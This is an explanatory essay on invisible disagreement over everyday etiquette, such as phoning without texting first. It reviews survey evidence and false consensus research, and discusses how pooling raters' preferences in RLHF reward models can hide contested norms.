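# Invisible disagreement over everyday etiquette and what it means for learning human preferences

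## What is invisible disagreement, and why does it matter to an AI assistant?

An everyday norm is an unwritten rule about whether an ordinary act is appropriate in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives the examples of how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. Other everyday norms cover reclining an airline seat or eating before everyone at the table has food. People often hold opposite rules about the same act, and their disagreement is invisible when people on each side overestimate how many others share their view. AI assistants run into such disagreements because they learn much of their sense of good conduct from people's judgements, then advise or act for people who may hold the opposite rule.

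Suppose that 60% of people slightly prefer that a colleague phone without texting first, and that the other 40% strongly object to it. All the numbers in this example are invented. A camp is the group of people who hold one of two opposed rules about the same act. Here, camp 1 likes the unannounced call and camp 2 wants a text beforehand.

Both attitudes exist outside the example. In The Irish Times' *‘I would never call someone without messaging first’* (2024), May Kelly, a teacher, describes an unscheduled call as "bizarre", and another interviewee describes it as "an intrusion". Katherine Bindley spoke to people on both sides for a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima reprinted. One of them, Aparna Paul, often calls people without warning. She recalls that a co-worker was "extremely annoyed" when she once phoned him about a task without writing first. Paul finds it "a little bit narcissistic"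 to expect an appointment for a two-minute call. Kelly and Paul both talk about their own rule as good manners rather than personal taste, so a person who breaks it looks inconsiderate or self-important to them.

### What people do, what they think, and what they think others think

It helps to distinguish a person's conduct, their personal view (what they think is appropriate) and the perceived norm (what they believe most others consider appropriate). Philosophers and social scientists draw much the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) separates behaviour from "personal normative beliefs", and both from "normative expectations", meaning beliefs about what others believe one ought to do.

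A person's own view, their conduct and the norm they perceive can easily differ. Someone in camp 1 who thinks colleagues hate surprise calls will text first, and an observer who sees only their conduct will place them in camp 2. Someone in camp 2 may answer an unwelcome call and chat pleasantly for ten minutes, so the caller doesn't learn that it was unwelcome. Conduct is therefore weak evidence of a personal view, and even weaker evidence of a perceived norm. Anyone who wants to know how far people disagree, and how far they realise it, has to ask about each of the three separately.

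In *Awareness Structures*, the sociologist Scheff makes a related distinction between two people's agreement on a proposition and their perception of that agreement. Combining the two gives four cases.

| | People know what the others think | People do not know |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree** | Open agreement | Pluralistic ignorance |
| **People disagree** | Open disagreement | Invisible disagreement |

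In the first of four imaginary offices, which has open agreement, everybody likes unannounced calls and knows that the others do too, so people phone. In the second, which has pluralistic ignorance, everybody would also welcome a call but believes that the others would mind. They all text instead, and every text strengthens the mistaken belief. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a research review, quotes an old formula for this condition: "no one believes, but everyone believes that everyone else believes".

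The other two offices both split 60 to 40. In one, the disagreement is open, perhaps because the staff have argued about it over lunch, and a considerate caller checks which camp a colleague belongs to. In the other, the disagreement is invisible because each camp thinks its own rule is the office's rule. A caller from camp 1 offends a colleague without suspecting any risk, and the colleague concludes that the caller knew better and did not care.

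Pluralistic ignorance and invisible disagreement are opposite errors, since people overestimate their differences in the first and their similarity in the second. Learning the truth solves the problem only in pluralistic ignorance. Once the staff who all secretly like calls find out that their colleagues do too, they can pick up the phone. The divided staff would still disagree after learning the truth, though they would know that they need a way to live with it.

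### Measuring how invisible a disagreement is

People can know what others think to varying degrees, so a number is more useful than a yes or no. A simple way to measure this is to ask people for their own view and then what percentage of people they think share it. Each camp's overestimate is its average guess minus its true share.

Let camp 1 guess that 80% of people share its view. The true figure is 60%, so camp 1 overestimates by 20 points. Let camp 2 guess that 70% share its own view, when only 40% do. Its overestimate is 30 points. Weighting each camp by its size gives the average for the whole population:

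0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24 points.

Each camp's figure should be reported alongside the average. A disagreement counts as invisible here only if both camps overestimate, and in an average, one camp's overestimate could offset the other's underestimate.

Each camp's guesses should be examined separately because averaging them together can hide the errors. Camp 2's guess that 70% of people object to unannounced calls is also a guess that 30% like them. The average guess across both camps about the share who like them is therefore 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60%, which is exactly the true figure. Readers of a survey that published only this average might conclude that people understand the norm perfectly, although members of both camps are badly wrong.

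*A century of pluralistic ignorance* explains why such errors cancel. They belong to the false consensus effect, in which people who hold a view think it is more common than people who reject it do. The effect is a correlation between people's own attitudes and their estimates of others' attitudes, so it can exist even when the group's average estimate is correct. The review defines pluralistic ignorance by an error in that average, and notes that it can occur together with false consensus.

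In the phone-call example, camp 1 estimates that 80% like unannounced calls, and camp 2 estimates that 30% do. The false consensus effect is the 50-point gap between these estimates, which equals the sum of the camps' overestimates of their own sizes, 20 and 30 points. But a gap can also appear when only one camp is wrong. If camp 2 had known its true size, it would have estimated that 60% like calls, and camp 1's error alone would have left a 20-point gap. Evidence of a false consensus effect is therefore good reason to suspect an invisible disagreement, but establishing one requires comparing each camp's estimate with the true figure.

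*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) provides a precedent for scoring agreement and knowledge separately. For each statement, respondents say whether they agree with it and whether they think most other people would. A "consensus" score measures how often a respondent sides with the majority, and an "awareness" score measures how often they correctly predict the majority's view. The method works for both people and AI models. However, the questions take only yes or no answers, so the awareness score can miss errors about the size of each camp. A member of camp 1 who correctly answers that most people accept unannounced calls gets full marks for awareness, even if they believe camp 2 is half its real size.

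### How an assistant learns from preferences

Today's assistants run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train these models further to be useful to the people who talk to them. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is used to teach qualities that nobody can write down as an exact rule, such as tact. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the method into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model.

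To collect preferences, the company usually has the language model write two replies to the same request. A rater, a person paid or asked to judge the replies, chooses the better one. The company repeats this with many requests and raters. It then trains a separate model, called a reward model, to give every reply a single score, so that the scores fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

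The link between scores and choices is commonly the Bradley-Terry model, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. If replies A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the scores are equal, each side has an even chance of winning. If A's score is one point higher, A should win about 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change these chances.

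In the last step, the assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model replaces the raters in this step, even on requests that no rater ever saw. This makes the method affordable, but it also means that a mistake in the scores can affect replies to many requests.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert places it beside instruction fine-tuning, in which the model learns to follow requests, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Etiquette questions have no such answers, and they fit most naturally under what Lambert calls preference fine-tuning, which deals largely with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. That stage still uses human choices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, writes in its system card for Claude Opus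 5 that it engages workers for "preference selection", and its separate summary of that model's training data (Anthropic, 2026) lists preference data used during reinforcement learning.

### Where the disagreement enters

Pooling raters is one way invisible disagreement enters an assistant's training. Suppose a user asks whether to phone a colleague about tomorrow's meeting. One reply advises phoning, and the other advises texting first. If 100 raters come from the population in the example and choose by their own etiquette, 60 pick the call and 40 pick the text. The data record each rater's choice, but not which camp the rater belongs to, or that the 60 cared a little and the 40 a great deal. A rater's own etiquette is therefore a hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't recorded in the data. Because the reward model gives each reply a single score, the advice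 to phone scores higher for every user, regardless of who the colleague is.

Disagreement among raters would cause this trouble even if they all knew about it, but it is harder to fix when they don't. A rater who knew that four colleagues in ten strongly object might well favour a reply that asks what this particular colleague prefers. A rater who thinks nearly everyone shares the rule sees little use for the question and may mark the reply down as fussy. Neither camp is likely to warn the company that the request was contested, because each simply thought one reply was better.

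Invisible disagreement can also mislead an assistant after training, when it interprets a single user's request. Suppose a user from camp 2 writes that a colleague "rudely" phoned without warning, and wants help with a stern message. The word "rudely" expresses both a personal view, that such calls are wrong, and a perceived norm, that the colleague must have known this. The user is the authority on the personal view, but the perceived norm is a belief about other people, and in this example it is false because most people slightly prefer the call. An assistant that mistakes one person's rule for everyone's will draft a reprimand for something the colleague probably considered friendly. It can make the same mistake in reverse when someone like Paul asks why a co-worker overreacted to a perfectly normal call.

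OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says that no single set of behaviours is ever likely to suit everyone. It gives this as a reason for investing in personalisation, while adding that a model's defaults are powerful. Personalisation is a good solution when a reply affects only the person who asked for it, but a phone call also affects the person who answers. An assistant can learn that its user loves unannounced calls and still have no information about whether the colleague who picks up likes them.

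### Why etiquette is unlike politics

People expect to disagree about politics. Parties, elections and opinion polls make the division visible, and most adults have met or heard someone on the other side. Scheff supposes that politically aware people on the left and right probably know that they disagree, and know that the other side knows it too. He leaves it to surveys to find out whether the same is true of the rest of the public. People can misjudge the size of a political camp, but they usually know it exists.

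People often get no warning that others disagree with them about everyday norms. *Communicating with people who disagree on “obvious” things*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, observes that known controversies are in a sense easy to handle, because people know to check for them. The harder topics are those that seem obvious to everyone present and that nobody has marked as controversial. The essay's leading example is political: many people in the author's circle assume that everyone wants the United States to beat China in AI. Conversely, some people must know that others disagree about unannounced phone calls, because newspapers have covered it. Visibility therefore doesn't depend exactly on the subject. It depends on whether the people involved have noticed that others disagree, and etiquette gives them fewer occasions to notice than an election does.

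The difference also affects the training of an assistant. A rater comparing two replies about abortion can guess that other raters hold the opposite view, and so may prefer the more balanced reply. A company can also list contested political topics and write instructions for them. The question about phoning a colleague is unlikely to be on that list, because the people writing it hold one view or the other themselves and may never have noticed that others disagree.

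## How much do people disagree about everyday conduct?

Pollsters sometimes ask about manners, and in the United States they find near-agreement on some ordinary acts and wide splits over others. Pew Research Center's *Almost half of Americans say people have gotten ruder* (2025) describes a survey from November 2024, in which 9,609 US adults judged eight things that people do in public. Pew recruits its panel by sampling home addresses at random and weights the answers to match the adult population. The margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 159 Final Topline* (2025) gives the full range of answers, in per cent:

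| Behaviour | Always acceptable | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking around other people | 1 | 4 | 17 | 28 | 49 |
| Taking a photo or video of someone without asking | 2 | 6 | 18 | 27 | 46 |
| Bringing a child into a place typically for adults | 1 | 6 | 24 | 33 | 36 |
| Visibly displaying swear words | 3 | 10 | 21 | 28 | 38 |
| Cursing out loud | 2 | 9 | 23 | 27 | 38 |
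| Playing music out loud | 1 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 26 |
| Wearing headphones while talking to someone | 3 | 14 | 26 | 28 | 29 |
| Bringing a pet into a shop | 3 | 11 | 40 | 28 | 17 |

Adults agree most about smoking, which 77% think is rarely or never acceptable around other people. They are most evenly split on bringing a pet into a shop, which 45% think is rarely or never acceptable and 54% think is acceptable at least sometimes.

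How even that split is depends on what people mean by "sometimes". Someone who accepts only guide dogs could choose it, and so could someone who objects only to large dogs in food shops. Excluding the 40% who gave this answer, people who object outnumber those who accept by about three to one (45% to 14%). On all eight questions, far more people answered "never" than "always". Most people who disagree with firm objectors think it depends, and few accept these acts unconditionally.

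The shares also give a rough idea of how often two people would disagree. If a share p of adults holds one view and everyone else holds the other, two adults chosen at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. Counting "sometimes" as acceptance, about 50% of pairs would disagree over pets in shops, 46% over cursing and 35% over smoking. Even when three-quarters of people share a view, more than a third of pairs disagree.

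Older adults were stricter on every question. Among people aged 65 and over, 89% said cursing out loud is rarely or never acceptable, compared with 38% of those under 30. For wearing headphones during a conversation, the figures were 76% and 36%. Age is still a poor guide to what a particular young person thinks, because young adults also disagree with each other. By the same formula, two people under 30 would disagree about cursing 47% of the time, compared with 20% for two people aged 65 and over.

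Other differences between groups are smaller. More women than men object to photographs taken without permission (78% compared with 69%). Pew Research Center's *Cursing Out Loud. Pets in Stores*, a quiz based on the same survey, reports that 11% of adults without a four-year college degree think playing music out loud is usually or always acceptable, compared with 5% of graduates. Pew found no major differences by political party.

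### Airline seats and tips

YouGov's *Airplane Etiquette* (2024) covers a narrower setting in more detail. In May 2024 the polling company asked 1,152 US adult citizens whether 30 things airline passengers do are acceptable. Respondents split almost evenly on making a phone call, which 37% found acceptable and 43% unacceptable, with 19% unsure. The margin of error is 3.9 points, so sampling error alone could explain this gap. Reclining a seat has clearer support, with 55% finding it acceptable and 26% unacceptable, but a passenger who reclines still has roughly a one-in-four chance of sitting in front of someone who thinks it is wrong.

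Passengers are just as divided about bringing a small dog on board (37% to 40%) and leaving an overhead light on in a dark cabin (38% to 36%). They largely agree about letting children play in the aisle, which 86% find unacceptable, and using a laptop on the tray table, which 81% find acceptable. Their judgments can depend heavily on how a passenger does something. Waking a seatmate to get to the bathroom is acceptable to 72%, but 53% object to climbing over one. A passenger who climbs over a sleeping neighbour to be considerate is therefore doing something most people object to.

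Older people also aren't stricter about everything. People over 65 are more likely than those under 30 to accept leaving an overhead light on (46% versus 29%) and climbing over a seatmate (40% versus 21%). Experience may matter too. YouGov reports that 56% of people who fly at least once a year object to phone calls on board, compared with 30% of people who never fly. These flyers may have sat through more calls, but they also differ from other people in income and age, and the poll can't separate these explanations.

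People's views on tipping vary much more than their behavior. In Pew Research Center's *Tipping Culture in America* (2023), a survey of 11,945 US adults, 21% saw tipping as more of a choice, 29% as more of an obligation, and 49% said it depended on the situation. Yet 92% of those who eat at restaurants with table service said they always or often tip there. A waiter who sees nearly every customer leave a tip can't tell which of them felt obliged to.

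For some kinds of etiquette, such as tipping, people's habits vary as widely as their views. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 133 Final Topline* (2023), 12% of coffee-shop customers always tip, 25% never do, and the rest fall in between. People also differ over how much to tip. After a restaurant meal with average food and service, 37% of respondents would tip 15%, 22% would tip 20%, and 18% would tip less than 15%.

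### Comparing 90 societies

National polls can't show whether people on different continents disagree more than neighbours do. For the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which was designed to compare societies, Eriksson, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024. They report the results in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025).

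The researchers chose 15 behaviours, including talking, eating, singing, flirting, arguing and using a mobile phone. They combined each with 10 situations, including a funeral, a library, a bus, a workplace and a party. This produced 150 scenarios, such as singing on a bus. Each participant rated a random selection of scenarios on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate", which the researchers recoded to run from −2.5 to 2.5. The study treats the average rating of a scenario in each society as that society's norm. A typical average is based on ratings from about 54 people.

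Some participants also chose the main problem that a disapproving person would see in a scenario. The options were that it was vulgar, that it was inconsiderate, that it made no sense, "other", or that nobody would disapprove.

Societies ranked the scenarios in much the same order, and people largely agree about the reasons for disapproval. Kissing in a job interview seems vulgar, laughing out loud in a library seems inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema seems senseless. Whether an act seems vulgar depends mostly on the act itself, but whether it seems inconsiderate depends heavily on where it happens. Together, vulgarity and inconsiderateness account for 72% of the variation in the 15 behaviours' average worldwide ratings.

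Differences between societies are related to "individualistic morality", meaning how far people put protecting individuals above loyalty, authority and purity. The Global Study measured this with nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Ethiopia scored lowest and Sweden highest. Societies with higher scores are more permissive overall and more relaxed about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. The score accounts for 57% of the variation in overall permissiveness across the 71 societies in the main analysis.

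Twelve of the behaviours and all ten situations came from an earlier survey that Gelfand and colleagues reported in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011). Between 2000 and 2003, they questioned 6,823 people in 33 nations to compare "tight" cultures, which have strong norms and little tolerance for breaking them, with "loose" cultures, which have weaker norms and more tolerance. Pakistan scored as the tightest nation and Ukraine as the loosest.

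Where the two surveys overlap, they show that norms changed little over twenty years, and that the changes that did occur were similar in most places. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies in the main comparison, by an average of 0.56 points on a scale five points wide. Listening to music on headphones gained 0.48 points, while flirting lost 0.34 and arguing lost 0.31. Vulgar behaviour became less acceptable overall, contrary to what the researchers had expected, although the average rating for cursing rose slightly, by 0.09.

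Both surveys drew heavily on students, so they mainly compare young people at the start of the century with young people now. They are therefore a poor test of the gap Pew found between generations alive at the same time.

### What an average hides

The Global Study is less informative about disagreement within a society because it reports averages. Its six possible answers are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, with no neutral option. A society's average can be 0 because half the people answer −0.5 and half answer 0.5, in which case hardly anyone has a firm opinion. The average is also 0 if half find the act extremely inappropriate (−2.5) and half find it extremely appropriate (2.5). The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, is 0.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

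An average can even point the wrong way. Suppose that the invented camps in the phone-call example used this scale. The 60% in camp 1, who slightly prefer an unannounced call, answer 0.5. The 40% in camp 2, who strongly object, answer −2.5. The average is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−2.5) = −0.7,

which suggests mild disapproval, although most people approve. Now imagine another population in which 80% answer −0.5 and 20% answer −1.5. Its average is also −0.7, but nobody in it approves of the call. Advice to text first would suit everyone in the second population, while in the first it would go against the preference of the majority.

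Averages become more informative towards the ends of the scale. Let s be the share of people who find an act inappropriate. Each of them answers −0.5 at most, and everyone else answers 2.5 at most, so the average can't be higher than

−0.5s + 2.5(1 − s) = 2.5 − 3s.

If a society's average rating for an act is 2, at most one person in six can object to it, but if the average is 1, as many as half could. Very low averages similarly limit how many people can approve of an act. The Global Study is therefore good evidence of consensus on scenarios with averages near either end of the scale, but there could be large groups who disagree about the scenarios in the middle.

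Only the spread of answers would reveal those camps, and no published figures seem to give it for these 150 scenarios. The standard deviations in the Global Study's table of changes describe differences between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), a later paper on the same data, calculates a "response dispersion" for each society, but this measures how much the society's average answers vary from one scenario to another. The Global Study's raw answers are online, so researchers could calculate the missing spreads.

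Research on politics suggests that it would be unwise to infer how much people disagree about etiquette from their average view. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) compares political attitudes in 155 countries on five dimensions. On every dimension, most of the variation is within countries, from 58% on the role of religion in government to 91% on economic left and right. A country's average position is also only weakly related to how divided its people are, with correlations from −0.23 to 0.24. Etiquette may be different, but there is no obvious reason to assume that a society with a moderate average contains mostly moderate people.

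For the United States, Pew's table shows how widely answers spread. If "never" counts as 1 and "always" as 5, the standard deviations run from about 0.9 for smoking to 1.1 for headphones. A population split equally between "never" and "always" would have a standard deviation of 2, so none of the eight behaviours comes close to that. Despite the even split over pets in shops, the standard deviation is only 1.0 because so many people chose the middle answer. Cursing and headphones have a clearer majority against them but a slightly wider spread. Which behaviour is most divisive therefore depends on whether one measures how evenly people split or how far apart their answers are.

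### The case that people mostly agree

Some researchers would say this emphasis on disagreement is exaggerated. In Mälardalen University's announcement, *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms*, Eriksson calls the high consistency across societies the study's most striking result. People everywhere think it is wrong to listen to music on headphones at a funeral and fine to do so while walking down the street. The ratings depend more on the situation than on the society.

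*Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that everyday norms follow regular patterns rather than local quirks. Its simple model predicts a norm from how much moral concern an act raises, what kind of concern it is, and how sensitive a society is to that kind. The model predicts 88% of the variance in everyday norms across the 150 scenarios and 90 societies. However, it predicts norms for whole societies, and it could do so perfectly even if half the people in each society disagreed with the other half.

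Studies within a single country have also found agreement. In 1974, Price and Bouffard asked American college students to rate how appropriate 15 behaviours were in 15 situations. The ratings depended mainly on the behaviour and the situation, and less on who gave them. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023), in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, revisited the question with 555 Americans and 37 behaviours. They divided the participants by gender, age, education or political ideology and compared the average ratings of each pair of groups. The correlation was always between 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 is the maximum.

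These correlations show that different groups put behaviours in nearly the same order. Fighting came last, with an average of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 9, and drinking water came first, with 7.70. Because these differences are so large, a disagreement about dogs or phone calls barely affects the correlation. A constant gap between two groups doesn't affect it at all, so the correlation would still be 1 if older people rated every behaviour one point lower than younger people did. A high correlation is therefore compatible with the 51-point age gap that Pew found over cursing. And because the researchers compared group averages, each group could be divided into the same two camps without affecting the result.

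People can rank acts the same way and still disagree about which ones are acceptable. Two colleagues may both think that a text message is the least intrusive way to get in touch, an unannounced call in working hours is more intrusive, and a call at midnight is the worst. If one accepts both the text and the working-hours call, and the other accepts only the text, they disagree about whether to phone despite ranking the options identically. Much of the evidence for consensus is about how people rank acts, while quarrels over etiquette tend to be about which acts are acceptable.

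Gelfand and colleagues report very high agreement within nations, averaging 0.99 on an index with a maximum of 1. But the index measures agreement on an overall score for how much everyday situations restrict behaviour, which combines each person's ratings of 180 pairings of a behaviour with a situation. If one person accepts singing on a bus but not arguing, and another accepts arguing but not singing, their scores for the bus could be identical even though they disagree about both acts.

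Even on this overall score, people in the same nation differ considerably. Nation accounts for about 31% of the variation in individuals' scores, according to a second statistic in the paper, the intraclass correlation. The remaining 69% comes from differences between people in the same nation and from measurement error. Both statistics can be correct because the agreement index compares people's scores with the scatter that random answers would produce, whereas the intraclass correlation compares differences within nations with differences between them.

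How much agreement a survey finds also depends on which acts it includes. The Global Study combined every behaviour with every situation, which produced many scenarios that few people would dispute, such as kissing in a job interview. YouGov chose "potentially contentious" behaviours, and Pew chose its eight while studying rudeness. Familiarity may matter as well. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), a study of people in five countries, participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. None of these surveys randomly sampled the situations people meet in a normal week, so the proportion of everyday norms in dispute is unknown. The polls do show that people split almost evenly over some ordinary acts, though the international studies found more agreement about many others.

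### What acceptability questions leave out

Most of these questions ask whether an act is acceptable, not how much people mind it. Someone might call eating on a bus "extremely inappropriate" but soon forget about it, while someone who chooses a milder answer about reclining seats might stay angry for the whole flight. Answers such as "rarely" and "never" don't measure how much people mind either, because they describe how often an act is acceptable.

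Pew's tipping survey shows why it is useful to ask how strongly people hold their views. When asked about businesses that suggest a tip on the bill or on a screen, 9% of adults were strongly in favour, 16% somewhat in favour, 18% somewhat opposed and 22% strongly opposed. More than half of the opponents felt strongly, compared with just over a third of the supporters. The imbalance was much greater for automatic service charges, which 50% strongly opposed and 3% strongly favoured. A question that offered only "acceptable" and "unacceptable" would have missed these differences in strength, and would also miss the difference between the two camps in the phone-call example.

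A rating of appropriateness can also mix a participant's own view with the norm they perceive. Someone who sees no harm in singing on a bus might still rate it as inappropriate because they know other passengers would stare. Some of the agreement in these surveys could therefore be about what other people will tolerate.

The international samples also have limits. The Global Study recruited participants through email, social media and survey companies, and did not try to represent each population. At least 55% of participants were students, and the average age was 27. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling reported that the share of students averaged 70% across societies. They also found that averages for students alone correlated at 0.98 with averages for the full samples, and took this as reassurance. But students make up most of the full samples, so the two sets of averages were bound to be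 similar. The people missing from such samples are mostly older, and in the United States older people disagree most with the young.

None of these surveys asked whether people should phone a colleague without texting first. YouGov's question about calls on a plane concerns noise in a shared cabin, and the Global Study's scenario of using a mobile phone at work doesn't specify who is calling whom. How many people accept or object to unannounced calls, and how strongly they feel, have yet to be measured.

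## Do people know that others disagree with them?

A poll can show that people disagree about a rule without showing whether they know others disagree. Psychologists have compared people's own answers with their guesses about others since at least 1931, when Katz and Allport found that students who admitted to more cheating thought more of their fellow students cheated. Ross, Greene and House named this pattern in *The “False Consensus Effect”* (1977), which tested for it among students at Stanford University.

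### The sandwich-board experiment

An experimenter asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board, a pair of placards that hang from the shoulders. Some boards read "Eat at Joe's" and others read "Repent". Students could refuse and still get course credit. Each student privately ticked a box to agree or refuse, then estimated what percentage of students would make each choice.

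Sixty percent of the students agreed and 40% refused. Averaged over the two signs, those who agreed guessed that 62% of students would agree, while those who refused guessed that 67% would refuse. Each group believed it was the majority, but the students who agreed overestimated their share by only 2 points, while those who refused overestimated theirs by 27.

Ross and colleagues also described the request to another 104 students and asked what they would do. The guesses were almost the same (61% and 30%), which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on facing a real decision. A further 320 students each read one of four short stories that ended in a choice. The table gives the true size of each camp and that camp's guess, in per cent. The larger camp comes first, except in "Repent", where students split evenly and those who agreed come first.

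| Situation | Larger camp | Its guess | Smaller camp | Its guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearing in a supermarket advertisement | 66 | 76 | 34 | 43 |
| Writing a term paper alone or in a group | 80 | 67 | 20 | 54 |
| Contesting or paying a speeding fine | 54 | 48 | 46 | 72 |
| Voting on the space programme | 60 | 61 | 40 | 48 |
| Wearing the "Eat at Joe's" board | 70 | 61 | 30 | 57 |
| Wearing the "Repent" board | 50 | 64 | 50 | 77 |

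All six cases show a false consensus effect. But an invisible disagreement requires both camps to overestimate their own size, and they did so in only three cases, once by a single percentage point. In the other three, the larger camp underestimated its size. For example, only a fifth of students wanted to write their paper in a group, but those students thought most others did too. The four-fifths who wanted to work alone thought only two-thirds of students shared their preference.

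Smaller camps were therefore more likely to be badly wrong. In the phone-call example, the smaller camp would be the people who object. Camp 1's 20-point overestimate is a made-up figure, and it is bigger than the overestimate of any larger camp at Stanford.

The way the researchers asked also matters, because people learn from a question that asks for two percentages adding up to 100 that there are two sides. The students who agreed to wear the board estimated that 38% would refuse, but they might not have thought about refusals at all if they hadn't been asked. Someone about to phone a colleague gets no reminder that other people may feel differently about calls.

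The effect also varied by topic. Another 80 students answered 34 questions about themselves and estimated how many college students were like them. Those who preferred brown bread guessed that 53% of students did, while those who preferred white bread guessed that 37% of students preferred brown. For everyday activities such as watching television and playing tennis, however, the guesses did not differ significantly.

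### What people infer about someone who chooses differently

Ross and colleagues suspected that when people think a choice is rare, they also infer a lot about the person who makes it. After deciding whether to wear the sandwich board, each student read short descriptions of two supposed earlier participants, one who had agreed and one who had refused. The students rated both on eight traits, including cooperativeness, shyness and cynicism. The researchers then added up how far each rating was from "average", in either direction.

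Students who had refused to wear the board drew stronger conclusions about the person who wore it (a total of 140) than about the person who did not (107). Students who had agreed drew almost equally strong conclusions about the two (120 and 125). So mainly the refusers treated the opposite choice as a sign of unusual character.

These totals measure how extreme and confident a judgement was, not how harsh it was. A refuser who thought the sign-wearer exceptionally cooperative would add as much to the total as one who thought them exceptionally uncooperative. Still, the pattern helps explain quarrels over manners. Someone who believes that hardly anybody phones without warning has reason to infer something about the caller from an unannounced call.

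### How large is the effect?

The gap between the two groups' estimates was 29 points for the sandwich board and averaged 17 points for the four stories. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, found a smaller gap. They showed 122 students at Brown University 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", and asked what percentage of people would agree with each. On every statement, students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than students who disagreed. The averages across all 40 statements were about 56% and 44%, a gap of 11 points.

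The researchers expected a small gap. They cite a 1985 review by Mullen and colleagues as showing that the effect shrinks when people estimate for a very broad population, judge many items, or give their own answer first. Their experiment had all three features. A survey about thirty rules of etiquette might therefore find a smaller effect than a survey about one rule, even if people were equally unaware of disagreement in both.

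The true figures for the 40 statements came from a national sample, so each camp's guess about its own size can be checked. Both camps overestimated their own size on only six statements. On 33 of the other 34, the smaller camp overestimated its size and the larger camp underestimated its own, much as in several of the Stanford cases. So a false consensus effect is far more common in these data than invisible disagreement in the strict sense.

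### Could both camps be reasoning well?

In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes objected that this behaviour might be sensible, because a person's own view is evidence about other people's views. Krueger and Clement explain the argument with an urn of 100 chips, each red or blue. They assume that every possible mixture, from no blue chips to all blue, is equally likely, which is called a uniform prior.

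Before anyone draws a chip, the best estimate is that half are blue. Drawing one blue chip rules out the all-red urn. It also makes the mostly blue urns more likely than the mostly red ones, because a blue chip comes out of them more often. Averaging over all the mixtures with their new probabilities gives an estimate of two-thirds. After n draws of which k are blue, the estimate is approximately

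(k + 1) / (n + 2).

A person who knows only their own view is like someone who has drawn one chip. If they like unannounced calls, they should estimate that (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 67%, of people like such calls. If they object, they have found no supporters in a sample of one and should estimate (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 33%. The two estimates are 33 points apart, although neither person has made a mistake. The students with the sandwich boards gave similar estimates, 62% and 33%.

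Good reasoning from so little evidence can still give the wrong answer. If 60% of people like unannounced calls, camp 1 will overestimate its size by 7 points and camp 2 by 27. So an invisible disagreement can arise even among people who reason as well as possible from what they know.

That defence weakens quickly once they know more. Suppose each person learns the views of 100 randomly chosen people, 40 of whom object to unannounced calls. Counting their own view, an objector knows of 41 objectors among 101 people and should estimate that (41 + 1) / (101 + 2) = 42/103, or about 41%, of people object. Someone who likes the calls knows of 40 objectors among 101 people and should estimate 41/103, or about 40%. The justified gap between the two estimates is 1 / (n + 2), where n is the number of views each person knows, including their own. The gap is about 33 percentage points when people know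 only their own view and about 1 point when they also know 100 others.

The same formula, used in reverse, shows that a gap of 29 points matches a sample of between one and two people, so the Stanford students guessed as if they knew almost nothing about their fellow students except their own choice. Perhaps they did know nothing else about something as odd as wearing a sandwich board. Someone who has worked in offices for twenty years has dealt with hundreds of colleagues, so the gap should be small. But they have mostly seen how those colleagues behave, which is weak evidence of what they think.

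### Do people use better information when they have it?

Krueger and Clement described the sandwich-board study to 222 students and asked what percentage of participants had agreed to wear the sign. The students then learned that one randomly chosen participant had agreed, then that three had, and finally that all of a set of 20 had. At the start, students who would have agreed themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would have refused. After the students heard about the 20, the two groups' estimates were still 15 points apart. The researchers calculated that one person's choice should by then have made a difference of less than 5 points.

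Some of this may happen because people are generally slow to learn from samples. After drawing 20 blue chips in a row from an urn, 97 other students estimated on average that 84% of its chips were blue, although the formula gives 95%. But slowness alone doesn't explain why people would give their own view more weight than a stranger's.

Another experiment showed that they do. Students said whether they agreed that "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", and then saw the answer of another person, supposedly chosen at random. Since about half of people agree with the statement, two opposite answers should roughly cancel out. But students who agreed and saw that the other person disagreed estimated that 59% of people would agree, while those who disagreed and saw that the other person agreed estimated 47%. Students expected the other person to overestimate support for his or her own answer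 by nearly as much as they did themselves, but they did not correct for this bias in their own estimates.

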